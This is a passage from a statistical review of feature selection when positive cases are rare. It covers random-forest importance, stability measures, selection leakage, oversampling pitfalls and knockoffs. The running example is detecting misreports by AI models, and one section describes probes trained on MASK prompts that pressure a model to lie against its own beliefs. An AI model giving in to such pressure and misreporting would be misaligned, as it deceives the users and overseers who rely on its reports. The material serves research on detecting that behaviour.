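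Even the strong candidates would be hard to find in the misreporting example. A strong candidate would score above 0.84, the score expected of the best useless candidate, in only about 23% of datasets.

A minority share of 10% hardly affected either the accuracy-based or the AUC-based importance in datasets of 1,000 cases, but it made both noticeably worse in datasets of 100. Janitza and colleagues point out that this is partly because the smaller datasets have only 10 minority cases, rather than 100. Strong candidates were less affected. With 100 cases and a 20% minority, both measures still ranked nearly all of them above the useless ones.

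*Random Forest Variable Importance-based Selection Algorithm in Class Imbalance Problem* (Nam and Han, 2023) adapted this design to compare five measures: Gini importance, accuracy-based permutation importance, AUC-based permutation importance, and the AUC-based measure combined with either undersampling, which uses fewer majority cases, or oversampling, which duplicates minority cases. It kept the 15 informative candidates but reduced the useless ones to 15. The simulated datasets had 50, 100, 250 or 500 cases and imbalance ratios of 1, 2, 10 or 20, and each forest had 200 trees.

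They ranked the 30 candidates by importance over 100 datasets and checked whether the strong ones took ranks 1 to 5, the moderate ones 6 to 10 and the weak ones 11 to 15. With 250 or 500 cases, all five measures put every candidate in the right group. The table shows the only settings with errors.

| Measure | 50 cases, ratio 10 | 50 cases, ratio 20 | 100 cases, ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate minority cases | 4 or 5 | 2 | 5 |
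| Accuracy-based permutation | 1 misplaced | 8 misplaced | 1 misplaced |
| AUC-based permutation | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| AUC-based, undersampling | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Gini | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AUC-based, oversampling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts are out of 15 informative candidates. A strong candidate in seventh place counts as misplaced even though it ranks above all the useless ones, so a count of eight does not necessarily mean that the screening missed eight informative candidates.

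Accuracy-based importance failed first, followed by the AUC-based version. With 2 minority cases and 48 majority cases, about 40% of trees have both minority cases in their bootstrap sample, leaving none to test on. Another 13% have neither, so they train on only one class and cannot learn anything. The remaining trees, fewer than half, each learn from one minority case and are tested on the other.

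### Why the ranks look better than a real study would

Each rank in the table combines 100 datasets, which averages out most of the chance variation that is the main difficulty in a real study. A researcher with one dataset should therefore not expect results as good as these.

In a single dataset with 2 minority and 48 majority cases, the AUC formula gives the best of 15 useless candidates an expected AUC of about 0.85, well above the 0.76 of a strong candidate. No ranking method could reliably separate the two, yet oversampling has a perfect score in this setting. All the measures were perfect with 250 cases at the same ratio. The minority class then has about 12 cases, and the best of the 15 useless candidates averages about 0.65, still slightly above the 0.64 of a weak candidate.

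Half of the candidates were also informative, so even a random choice would be right half the time. *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (2025) notes that in many scientific applications only a few of the measured variables matter. The minimum list length that knockoffs impose (10 selections for a target of 10%) can then be too strict. The paper proposes a way to choose the target after seeing the data while keeping a valid guarantee.

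Other work suggests that a few hundred cases may be too few. *Variable selection for clinical prediction models in low-dimensional data* compared traditional regression with machine-learning methods and concluded that satisfactory and stable results required at least 500 observations, even without a large number of candidate variables. Two methods based on random forests did well at that size.

### Oversampling, undersampling and Gini importance

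Undersampling balances the classes by discarding information. In Nam and Han's version, each tree draws as many majority cases as there are minority cases. With 2 minority cases, each tree trains on only four draws, two per class. With 100 cases in total and a ratio of 20, each tree trains on about ten. In that setting, undersampling misplaced three candidates, while the plain AUC-based measure misplaced none.

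Oversampling keeps every majority case and duplicates minority cases until the classes are equal in size. Nam and Han did this before training the forest, which undermines the out-of-bag test. If 2 misreports become 48 rows, each appears about 24 times, and the chance that a tree's bootstrap sample misses every copy of a given misreport is about one in a trillion. Each tree is therefore tested on copies of misreports it was trained on, so the measured AUC partly reflects memorization.

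This may also explain why Gini importance did well, since it is calculated entirely from the training cases. Both measures can use all of the rare cases because neither needs to set any aside. But chance patterns in the training data also raise both scores. These patterns differ between datasets, so their effects largely cancel out over 100 datasets but remain in any single one.

Nam and Han's candidates were also unusually favourable to Gini importance. All 30 were continuous and had nearly the same distribution, so each offered a similar number of possible cut-offs. The simulation therefore could not reveal the bias that Strobl and colleagues found towards candidates with many cut-offs. That bias could completely change the ranking in the misreporting table.

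A label permutation test corrects for the distortion from oversampling, as it does for Gini's bias, provided the researcher duplicates the new minority cases and trains a new forest after every shuffle of the labels. For the two-forest test, the researcher must divide the cases before duplicating any, because otherwise copies of one misreport could end up in both halves.

Nam and Han also tried their measures on 19 existing datasets, most of them real, with ratios of 2 or more. They used each measure to choose candidates and trained a forest on them. The oversampled measure gave a higher AUC than a standard accuracy-based method on 17 datasets. Compared with the plain AUC-based measure, it gave a higher AUC on 11 datasets and a lower one on 8, and the overall difference was not significant. These results concern prediction, and nobody knows which candidates in the real datasets were truly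 informative.

### A rare class with more cases

Imbalance can cause errors even when the minority class is fairly large. Oh (2026), in *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain*, simulated 2,000 cases with 50 candidates, 10 of which were informative, meaning that their average was different in the minority class. With 20 majority cases for each minority case, the minority class had about 95 cases. Each method built a list of ten candidates by forward selection, which starts with no candidates and repeatedly adds the one that most improves a forest's out-of-bag predictions. The table gives the average number of informative candidates in each method's list over five splits of the data.

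| How the method measures improvement | Ratio 1 | Ratio 5 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9.2 | 8.6 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Brier score | 9.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Average change in the true label's probability | 9.6 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| The same, ignoring decreases | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Every list has ten entries, so a useless candidate takes the place of each informative one that is missed. At a ratio of 20, selection by accuracy therefore filled about a third of the list with useless candidates. Selection by accuracy would also return ten candidates if none were informative, so the study measures the quality of a ranking, not the reliability of a test.

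The last row is Oh's own method. Adding a useless candidate slightly raises or lowers each case's predicted probability at random. Oh calculates that ignoring the decreases removes about two-thirds of the variance that this noise adds to the score. But the score then doesn't reflect any harm a candidate does. A candidate that improves 30% of predictions by 0.10 and worsens the other 70% by the same amount scores 0.03, higher than the 0.02 for a candidate that improves every prediction by 0.02.

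Oh warns that this could matter most with a rare class, where small gains for the majority can outweigh real harm to the minority. At a ratio of 20, forests trained on Oh's selections detected fewer minority cases (31%) than forests trained on the Brier selections (35%), even though the Brier lists contained more useless candidates. The method that best finds informative candidates therefore does not necessarily detect the most misreports.

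Forward selection also works poorly when two candidates are informative only in combination, because neither helps until the other is already on the list. Oh simulated 1,500 cases with two candidates like those in Guyon and Elisseeff's four clumps, where neither is related to the label on its own. None of the five ways of measuring improvement found the pair in more than one of five attempts.

### Thresholds based on minimal depth

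Demaria (2025), in *On feature selection in double-imbalanced data settings*, studied minimal depth, a measure of importance that does not use prediction errors. A candidate's minimal depth is the number of levels between the top of a tree and the first split that uses the candidate. It is 0 if the tree uses the candidate in its first split. Informative candidates tend to appear near the top, so a small depth suggests relevance.

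The usual threshold is the average depth expected for a useless candidate. If a tree chooses among p candidates at random and has ℓ_d splits at depth d, the chance that a given one first appears at depth d is

P(depth = d) = [1 − (1 − 1/p)^ℓ_d] × (1 − 1/p)^(ℓ₀ + ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_(d−1))

The first factor is the chance that at least one split at depth d uses the candidate, and the second is the chance that no earlier split did. A method based on this threshold keeps candidates whose depth is below the distribution's average.

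By "double imbalance" Demaria means unequal classes combined with far more cases than candidates. This is the opposite of the usual problem in AI evaluation, where cases are scarce. Very large datasets produce very deep trees, which push the threshold so high that almost every candidate passes. Demaria's correction replaces p with a smaller number, p × ψ, where

ψ = ln(n/p) / (√(n/p) + ln p)

and n is the number of cases. With a smaller number in place of p, the formula expects a useless candidate to appear sooner, so the threshold becomes stricter.

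Demaria tested the correction on 25,000 simulated cases with an imbalance ratio of 6 and 45 candidates, of which 20 were noise. For these data ψ is 0.23, so the formula treats the 45 candidates as if there were about 10. Averaged over 100 runs, the usual threshold kept all 45 candidates, while the corrected one removed the irrelevant ones. Demaria does not report rates of false and missed selections. The correction also shortened the lists of selected candidates on three public datasets, for example from 14 to 6 on census data.

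With a ratio of 6, the simulated minority class has more than 3,500 cases, so the result cannot be generalized to a study with six minority cases. The correction also cannot be applied to the misreporting table. When candidates outnumber cases, ln(n/p) is negative, which makes the corrected number of candidates negative. With 40 responses and 200 candidates, it is about −56, and the formula no longer gives valid probabilities.

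### What simulated tables leave out

In the simulations by Janitza and colleagues and by Nam and Han, the informative candidates differ from the useless ones only in their averages. All candidates are also independent of one another within each class, whereas real metrics overlap. When Li and colleagues added their mixed columns, the original version of Boruta kept all ten informative candidates and five others. Those five are errors under some definitions of relevance but not others.

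Many real candidates can also share an influence unrelated to the property being studied. Chowdhury and Kamal (2026), in *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features*, examined gene activity in 10,469 tumours. About a third of the genes that passed a first filter were correlated, within each cancer type, with a measure of sample quality. Removing these genes did not reduce accuracy. In an AI study, response length or prompt difficulty might have a similar influence. If misreports happen to be longer, every candidate that depends on length will look informative.

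Simulated labels are also always correct. If a measurement has a true AUC of 0.8 but one of the 6 responses labelled as misreports is actually honest, the expected AUC falls to 0.75. One undetected misreport among the 34 other responses would instead lower it by only about 0.01, because that group is larger. These figures assume that the mistakes are random. If confident wording leads both the human reviewers and an automatic grader to make the same mistakes, the grader's scores will match the incorrect labels, and a useless measurement can pass every test.

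The simulated cases are also independent, while real models come in families. Suppose 3 of 13 models show some behaviour, and all 3 are versions of the same base model. Any metric that reflects a trait unique to that family, such as its tokeniser (the component that splits text into units), separates the classes perfectly. If the researcher shuffles the labels as though the models were independent, this metric gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/286. Adding more metrics does not help, because many of them may also reflect traits of that family.

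Some studies make their tests more realistic by inventing only part of the data. *Nonparametric IPSS* (2025) compares 14 methods, including Boruta, the two-forest test and five versions of knockoffs. One of its two simulations uses real gene measurements as candidates and generates the outcome from a chosen few of them. Janitza and colleagues kept real outcomes from a study of RNA editing in plants and added a shuffled copy of each of the 43 candidates, so at least the copies were certain to be useless. They then removed edited cases to make the classes unequal. AUC-based importance had its largest advantage over the accuracy-based version when the minority share was between 5% and 15%.

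Oh's results suggest how much such realism can matter. Oh measured how similar the selected lists were across different parts of the data, on a scale where 1 means identical lists and 0 means no more overlap than chance. On the simulated table with a ratio of 20, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.85 when decreases were ignored. On real lung tumour data with the same ratio, 10,935 genes and 70 minority cases, it went from 0.30 to 0.29.

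## Repeating the selection on real data

In real data, nobody knows which candidates are informative, so researchers can't count a method's mistakes as they do in simulations. They can, however, rerun the method on slightly different data and check whether it selects the same candidates. The amount of agreement is called the method's stability. Researchers usually vary the data by splitting the cases at random, drawing bootstrap samples or adding noise. Stability selection uses the same kind of repetition to limit false selections. Low agreement suggests that a list depends heavily on a few cases, but high agreement is harder to interpret.

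### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of candidates on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose a researcher draws two random subsets of the 40 responses in the misreporting example, ranks the 200 candidates by AUC in each, and keeps the top ten. If the lists share 4 candidates, they contain 16 distinct candidates in total, so the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25.

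The Jaccard overlap does not correct for chance. Two random lists of ten from 200 candidates share 0.5 candidates on average, so sharing 4 is far more than expected by chance. With only 20 candidates, random lists of ten would share 5 on average, so sharing 4 would be fewer than expected by chance. The Jaccard overlap is 0.25 in both cases.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 published measures and found that none had all five of the properties they wanted, one of which was a correction for chance. They proposed a new one:

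stability = 1 − (average of s² over all candidates) / [(k/d)(1 − k/d)]

Here d is the number of candidates and k is the average length of the lists. For each candidate, s² is p(1 − p) × M/(M − 1), where M is the number of lists and p is the share of them that include the candidate. The numerator measures how much the selections vary, and the denominator is the variation expected from random lists. Identical lists score 1 and random lists average 0, as on the scale that Oh used.

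In the example, 12 candidates appear on only one of the two lists. Each has an s² of 0.5, and all other candidates have an s² of zero. The average over 200 candidates is 6/200, or 0.03. The denominator is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, so the stability is 1 − 0.03/0.0475, or 0.37. With 20 candidates instead of 200, it would be −0.20. Nogueira and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.40 as poor and values above 0.75 as excellent, a scale they take from research on agreement between human raters.

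### Subsets that share cases

Overlapping subsets tend to produce similar lists even when every candidate is useless, and the correction for chance does not account for this. A simple calculation, not a published result, shows how large the effect can be. If each subset is a random 70% of the responses, two subsets share about 70% of their cases, so a useless candidate's AUCs in the two have a correlation of about 0.7. With 200 independent useless candidates, the two top-ten lists would share about four candidates, as many as in the example, so a stability of 0.37 is not evidence that any candidate is informative.

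Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, found the same problem in four breast cancer datasets. They compared gene lists from subsets with many patients in common, from subsets with none in common, and from different datasets. Several methods looked much more stable when the subsets shared many patients than in the other two comparisons. Subsets with no shared patients gave a good indication of how well lists would agree between datasets. In the misreporting example, however, splitting the data into two such subsets would leave only three misreports in each.

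### A large study of stability

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested how stable common importance measures are on 13 classification and 13 regression datasets. The smallest had 71 cases and 4,088 genes, and the largest had 52,397 blog posts and 280 candidates. For each dataset, they made 100 random splits, trained models on 70% of the cases and tested predictions on the rest. They compared the ten most important candidates from different splits by average overlap, which is the share of candidates that two lists have in common in the top one, the top two and so on up to the top ten, averaged over the ten depths.

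No method was the most stable on every dataset. On average, random forests with either permutation or Gini importance were the most stable, while Shapley values and measures based on neural networks were the least. A method's stability could also vary greatly between datasets. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients, scored 0.81 on tumour gene data but 0.22 on DNA sequencing data.

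Different methods often selected different candidates even when trained on the same cases. In classification, most pairs of methods had an average overlap of only 0.2 to 0.3. Ridge logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM) gave the same prediction for 92% of test cases, but their lists had an average overlap of 0.34. More accurate methods were not generally more stable. After a Bonferroni correction, accuracy and stability were significantly related in only two of the 13 classification datasets. A researcher therefore can't infer from a forest's good predictions that its list of important candidates will be stable.

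The average overlap is not corrected for chance, so scores are hard to compare between datasets. For two random rankings of d candidates, it averages 5.5/d when d is at least ten. That is 0.34 for the study's dried bean dataset, with 16 candidates, and 0.0004 for the tumour data, with 13,244. Gan and colleagues found more stable rankings in regression than in classification, but several of their regression datasets had 13 candidates or fewer, so chance may explain part of the difference. Any two of their training sets also shared about 70% of cases, so rankings from entirely new data would probably agree less.

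### Gene lists for breast cancer

Gene-expression researchers have worked on this problem the longest, because different teams kept publishing gene lists for the same cancer that barely overlapped. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, combined eight breast cancer datasets into one with 1,372 tumours. Kim drew 200 random samples of a given size, selected the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival in each, and compared every pair of lists.

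Two lists shared an average of 1.3% of their genes when each sample had 100 tumours, and 16.6% when each had 600. This increase comes partly from shared tumours, since two random samples of 600 from 1,372 have about 260 in common, or 44% of each sample. Kim cites an earlier estimate that a 50% overlap between gene lists would require 2,000 to 3,000 tumours.

Predictions agreed far more than the lists did. Classifiers trained on different samples of 100 tumours gave the same prediction for 83% of test patients, rising to 97% with 500 tumours. But the lowest average error rate was about 35%, so the classifiers often agreed on the wrong answer.

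### Why stability can mislead

The overlap between gene lists can be low even when the genes are informative, because many genes carry similar information and small changes in the data determine which of them reach the top 100. Methods that avoid redundancy, such as the lasso, lower the overlap further. Suppose a table of 200 candidates includes ten near-copies of word count, and a lasso always selects exactly one of them, each equally often. The selected feature carries nearly the same information every time, but the lasso's stability by Nogueira's formula is only about 0.10. With two near-copies, it would be about 0.50.

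Some stability measures give partial credit when a candidate on one list is similar to a candidate on the other. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared six of these with an unadjusted measure on all 16,384 possible pairs of lists from seven candidates. All six gave very different results from the unadjusted measure. The researcher therefore needs to decide in advance whether two lists disagree when one has word count and the other has sentence count. They do if the researcher is claiming that one particular metric matters, but not if the researcher only wants to know whether length matters.

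Conversely, a candidate can be selected every time because of a confounder, a separate factor related to both the candidate and the label. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested whether sets of genes, known as signatures, were associated with survival in 295 breast cancer patients. Signatures of the effects of laughter after a meal and of social defeat in mice were significantly associated with survival, as were more than 90% of random signatures with over 100 genes. Of 47 published breast cancer signatures, 28 were not significantly better than random ones of the same size.

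The main confounder was how fast the tumour's cells were dividing, which affects survival and is correlated with more than half of the measured genes. Adjusting for it removed nearly all of the association between the signatures and survival. The published signatures ranked almost identically in a second group of patients, with correlations of at least 0.97 between their effect sizes, but this reproducibility did not show that the biological process behind each signature drives the disease.

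*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that Venet and colleagues tested the laughter and mouse signatures on only one group of patients, and argues that a signature without a real biological basis would fail on others. This is true of a signature that succeeded by luck, but not of one that tracks cell division, because cell division matters in every group. In the second group, 52% of 1,890 signatures from all areas of biomedicine were still associated with overall survival. Similarly, a metric that merely tracks response length could be selected repeatedly, even on new responses.

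A method can be stable because its selections barely depend on the labels. Haury and colleagues found that two of their methods produced more stable lists than random selection but less accurate predictions. Both tended to select genes with low activity and a few extreme values, almost regardless of the patients' outcomes. In an AI study, a method might tend to select sparse SAE features in the same way. To check, a researcher can shuffle the labels once, repeat the selection on subsets of the shuffled data, and compare the lists with the originals. If many of the same candidates appear, the selection probably depends on something other than the labels.

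### Selection leakage

Another way to check a list is to test whether its candidates predict the label in cases not used to choose them. Cross-validation divides the cases into several parts, called folds, and tests a classifier on each fold after training it on the others. Selection leakage occurs when the researcher chooses the candidates using all the cases and then cross-validates only the classifier, because the test cases have already influenced that choice.

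In the misreporting example, the best of 200 useless candidates has an expected AUC of about 0.84. If the researcher selects that candidate before cross-validation and uses it to rank the responses in each test fold, the cross-validated AUC will also be about 0.84. If the researcher instead repeats the selection for each fold, using only the training cases, the expected AUC is 0.5.

In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) demonstrated the problem on two well-known datasets, one with 62 colon tissue samples and 2,000 genes, and the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. They added genes one at a time to a linear classifier, choosing those that gave the lowest error in leave-one-out cross-validation, where each sample is its own fold. With three genes, this error was 6.5% for the colon data and zero for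 the leukaemia data. When they repeated the gene selection within each fold of a ten-fold cross-validation, the error rates were about 15% and 5%. Even these may be slightly too low, because they had already used all the samples to narrow each dataset to 400 genes.

The mistake still appears in recent work. In *Adaptive kernel-density approach for imbalanced binary classification*, Nishimura, Sakumura and Ikeda (2025) applied Boruta to each of four medical datasets "before training" and then ran five-fold cross-validation, which suggests that the test cases helped to choose the features. Their lung cancer dataset had 9 minority cases, 23 majority cases and 56 candidate features. With Boruta, a random forest's G-mean (the square root of the product of the accuracies in the two classes) rose from 0 to 0.71. Some of this gain may come from removing uninformative features, and some may come from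 leakage.

Some forms of leakage are subtler. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes researchers who build several gene lists from the training cases but use the test cases to pick the best list. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* examines the bias from trying ten types of classifier, some with several settings, and reporting the lowest error.

### Oversampling before the split

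Oversampling before the split causes a similar error, for the same reason it undermined Nam and Han's out-of-bag tests. Suppose a researcher copies the 6 misreports until they fill 34 rows, to match the 34 ordinary responses, and then divides the 68 rows into five folds. Each misreport has five or six identical rows, and the chance that all of them fall in the same fold is at most about 1 in 600. Nearly every misreport in a test fold therefore has an identical copy in the training data.

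A classifier that gives each response the label of the most similar training case would then identify almost every misreport, even if all 200 candidates were random noise. It would also classify about 82% of the ordinary responses correctly, because about 27 of the 33 distinct responses in its training data are ordinary. Its measured balanced accuracy would be about 91%, although the true value is 50%.

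SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates artificial minority cases by blending similar real ones. If it runs before the train-test split, the training set can contain blends of test cases, and some of the test cases can be artificial ones.

### Nested cross-validation with few minority cases

Nested cross-validation prevents these errors by repeating the whole analysis within each training set:

1. Divide the real cases into folds, spreading the minority cases evenly and keeping related cases, such as responses to the same prompt, together.
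2. Set one fold aside. Use only the other folds to select candidates, oversample, and train the classifier. If the classifier has settings to tune, compare them in a second cross-validation within these folds, repeating the selection and oversampling there too.
3. Test the classifier on the fold that was set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every fold and average the results.

The researcher then runs the same procedure on all the cases to get a final list. The cross-validated score estimates how well the procedure works, but it doesn't show whether any particular candidate on the list is informative.

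Repeating the selection within each training set is less effective when minority cases are scarce, because each training set has even fewer of them. With 6 misreports and five folds, four of the test folds have one misreport each and the other has two. A typical training set has 5 misreports and 27 ordinary responses. The best of 200 useless candidates then has an expected AUC of about 0.88, compared with 0.84 in the full table, so informative candidates are harder to find. Tuning would divide those 5 misreports again, so it may be better to fix the settings in advance.

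The score is also imprecise. A test fold with one misreport and seven ordinary responses has only seven pairs to rank. If a procedure selects only useless candidates, its AUC averaged over the five folds has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so it would exceed 0.64 about one time in six. Ambroise and McLachlan recommend ten folds because leave-one-out results vary more, but at least four of the ten here would have no misreports and therefore no AUC.

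Repeating the analysis with different random folds shows how much the score depends on the split. *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same* describes how researchers did this with published gene studies and found that many had reported overly optimistic success rates. But repetition does not add any misreports, and if one of the six is unusual, it is unusual in every split.

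As with Boruta, the researcher can check the whole procedure by repeatedly shuffling the labels and rerunning it. Without leakage, the average AUC should be close to 0.5.

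## Experiments on network activations: scarce positives and random-network controls

Much of the evidence on repeated selection comes from gene data. Network activations pose the same problem in a more extreme form, since one layer of a language model can have thousands of candidate features while a researcher may have only a few confirmed misreports. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested how well probes work when trained on so few examples.

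### Ten positives or fewer

Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam test used emails and Google's Gemma-2-9b. Their honesty test used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and MASK, a benchmark that first establishes a model's beliefs and then uses prompts that pressure it to contradict them. For example, a prompt might say that the user's boss has the wrong completion date for the Eiffel Tower and that the model must agree with the boss. Both tests kept only examples where the model could give the right answer, so that the probes would not simply detect missing knowledge.

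They compared 13 kinds of probe, training each once with all the negative examples (1,750 for spam, 340 for honesty) and once with only as many negatives as positives. They repeated this for ten random splits of the data and tested the probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The scores were AUC and recall at a 1% false positive rate, which is the share of positives a probe catches when its cut-off flags 1% of the negatives. The table shows how the extra negatives changed these scores, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUC.

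| Test data | Positives used in training | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives reduced recall for probes trained on emails and tested on text messages, so the benefit of adding them may not carry over to a new kind of data.

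A simple probe based on the difference between the class averages shows why the gains from extra negatives are limited. If both classes have variance σ², the variance of that difference is σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 3 positives and 3 negatives, the term in brackets is 0.67. With 3 positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.33, the same as with 6 of each. For this probe, even unlimited negatives reduce the variance no more than doubling a balanced training set would. With 100 positives, extra negatives still nearly halve the variance, but it is already so small that the probe improves little.

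The averages in the table leave out the weaker probes. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each part of the text, had lower AUCs when trained with all the negatives. The balanced test sets also understate the share of flagged responses that would be false alarms when misreports are rare. If one response in 1,000 is a misreport, a cut-off with a 1% false positive rate flags about ten ordinary responses for every actual misreport.

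Tyagi and Heimersheim also added positives to the spam test by asking GPT-4o-mini to write new spam emails modelled on the real ones. For the five best probes, doubling the positives this way worked best, raising AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Across all 13 probes, tripling worked best. Average performance fell when they multiplied the positives by 10 or 20, perhaps because the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style, but SAE probes kept improving.

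The researchers read the synthetic emails and found that some were very similar to each other. Near-copies can help train a probe, but a significance test should not count them as new cases. If all three real spam emails mention a prize, most of the synthetic ones probably will too, and a feature that responds to mentions of prizes will seem to have far more support than three emails can give.

### What 1,024 features can show

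Tyagi and Heimersheim used only training examples to choose the 1,024 features for Gemma's SAE probe, so the test AUC is a fair score for the whole probe, but it does not show that each feature is informative.

The method always selects 1,024 features, however many are informative. If only 50 of the SAE's 16,384 features were informative, at least 974 of the selected ones would be uninformative. The probe could still predict well, because its lasso penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. A nonzero weight isn't good evidence that a feature is informative either, since the lasso can also give weight to a feature that fits the training data by chance.

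Ranking by the raw difference in averages also favours features with large values. Suppose a useless feature has a standard deviation of 10, and an informative one has a standard deviation of 1 and a true difference of 2 between the classes. With 3 positives and many negatives, the useless feature's difference in averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5.8, so it outranks the informative one about 73% of the time. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge this weakness and cite earlier work which found that adjusting for scale improves prediction only when the probe uses fewer than 32 features. A long list can include the useful features even if it also contains many useless ones, but it is little help to someone who wants to know which are useful.

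Abundant negatives make it possible to test individual features. If 16,384 useless features were independent and had no tied values, about 819 of them would rank all of 3 positives above all of 3 negatives. With 1,750 negatives, the expected number falls to about 0.00002. A feature could pass a Bonferroni correction with only 3 positives if it ranked the positive higher in at least 99.2% of positive-negative pairs. With a single positive, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,751, so no feature could pass. These figures are only a guide for SAE features, which have many ties at zero.

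### SAE probes compared with ordinary probes

SAE features might help when labels are scarce, because a probe could rely on a few meaningful units instead of thousands of raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification datasets with Gemma-2-9B. They imitated a researcher who trains several kinds of probe, picks the one with the best validation AUC, and uses it on new cases. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the candidates.

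With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues then reduced the training data to as few as 2 examples and, in a separate experiment, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. The main results also held for Llama-3.1-8B.

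With 4 to 12 training examples, Kantamneni and colleagues held out two at a time for validation, and with 2 or 3 they had to choose settings by performance on the training data. Several probes often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of SAE probes. At these sizes, the experiment therefore mostly shows the effect of using an SAE probe by default. The most extreme imbalance they tested, 5% positives, is also much milder than Tyagi and Heimersheim's 1,750 negatives for a few positives.

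The SAE probes' success rate depended heavily on the baseline. On about 20% of datasets, SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text beat ordinary probes that read only the last token. The share fell to about 9% when Kantamneni and colleagues added an ordinary probe that could also draw on the whole text.

They also found single features that predicted labels well for irrelevant reasons. One feature had an AUC of about 0.99 on each of three news-topic datasets, apparently because it tracked text length. Another separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and human ones in a space. A third detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences.

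Correcting for multiple tests cannot remove features like these, because they really are related to the labels in the dataset. A test for conditional relevance can help, but only if the researcher includes text length or the final character among the candidates.

A feature's apparent errors are sometimes errors in the labels. In a grammar dataset, one feature flagged many ungrammatical sentences that were labelled as correct, such as "He will can go". When three language models judged 1,000 sentences from the dataset, their majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. An ordinary probe revealed the same kind of labelling error.

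### Knockoffs for SAE features

Enkhbayar used knockoffs to limit false discoveries among SAE features from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, made a knockoff of each, and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to all 1,024 columns. Each feature's statistic W was the absolute value of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff's coefficient. At a target FDR of 10%, knockoff+ set the cut-off for W at 0.158 and selected 129 features. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

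Narrowing the list to 512 features does not bias the test, because the selection does not use the labels. But it does exclude rarely active features, which could include those that respond to a rare behaviour.

The normal approximation is a more serious problem. Enkhbayar says that the guarantee does not assume normality, but it does require accurate knockoffs, and these came from a normal distribution. Two of the ten features with the largest W were active in only 5% and 6.5% of sentences, while their knockoffs would almost never be exactly zero.

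In simulations, such mismatches can raise the FDR. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) includes a test with sparse variables that were only weakly correlated but strongly dependent in other ways. Knockoffs that matched only the averages and correlations failed to control the FDR. A simulation in *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) drew data from a mixture of normal distributions, with 10 informative candidates, 10 useless ones correlated with them, and 10 unrelated ones. Knockoffs based on a single normal distribution led to an FDR of 56%, compared with 18% for valid knockoffs, because the procedure selected many of the correlated useless candidates.

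*Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) proves, however, that normal knockoffs can control the FDR in large samples even when the data are not normal. The proof requires enough informative candidates with strong effects, and these effects must be stronger if the data have heavy tails. Enkhbayar does not check whether SAE features meet such conditions. Researchers could test the method by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a few chosen features, and counting the false selections. *Knockoffs for the mass* uses artificial labels this way on other datasets.

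Even with valid knockoffs, several of the study's conclusions would not follow. The FDR is an average over repetitions of a study, so more than 10% of the 129 discoveries could be false, although Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report 10% as the maximum. The results also come from a single random set of knockoffs, and another set could give a different list.

Enkhbayar also reports that the average W of the selected features is 5.40 times the average absolute W of the others, well above a "typical threshold" of 2 to 3. But the features were selected for having the largest W, so some separation is certain. If all 512 values came from one normal distribution centred on zero, the ratio for the top 129 would be about 2. Cohen's d, the gap between the group averages divided by their typical standard deviation, would be about 2.7, higher than the study's 1.79.

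The accuracy of 77.4% is also weak support, because it was measured on the training sentences. A least-squares classifier fitted to 1,024 columns of pure noise would get about 72% of 4,096 balanced training labels right. A lasso penalty would lower that 72%, but the classifier would have to be tested on new sentences to find out how much of the 77.4% reflects real information.

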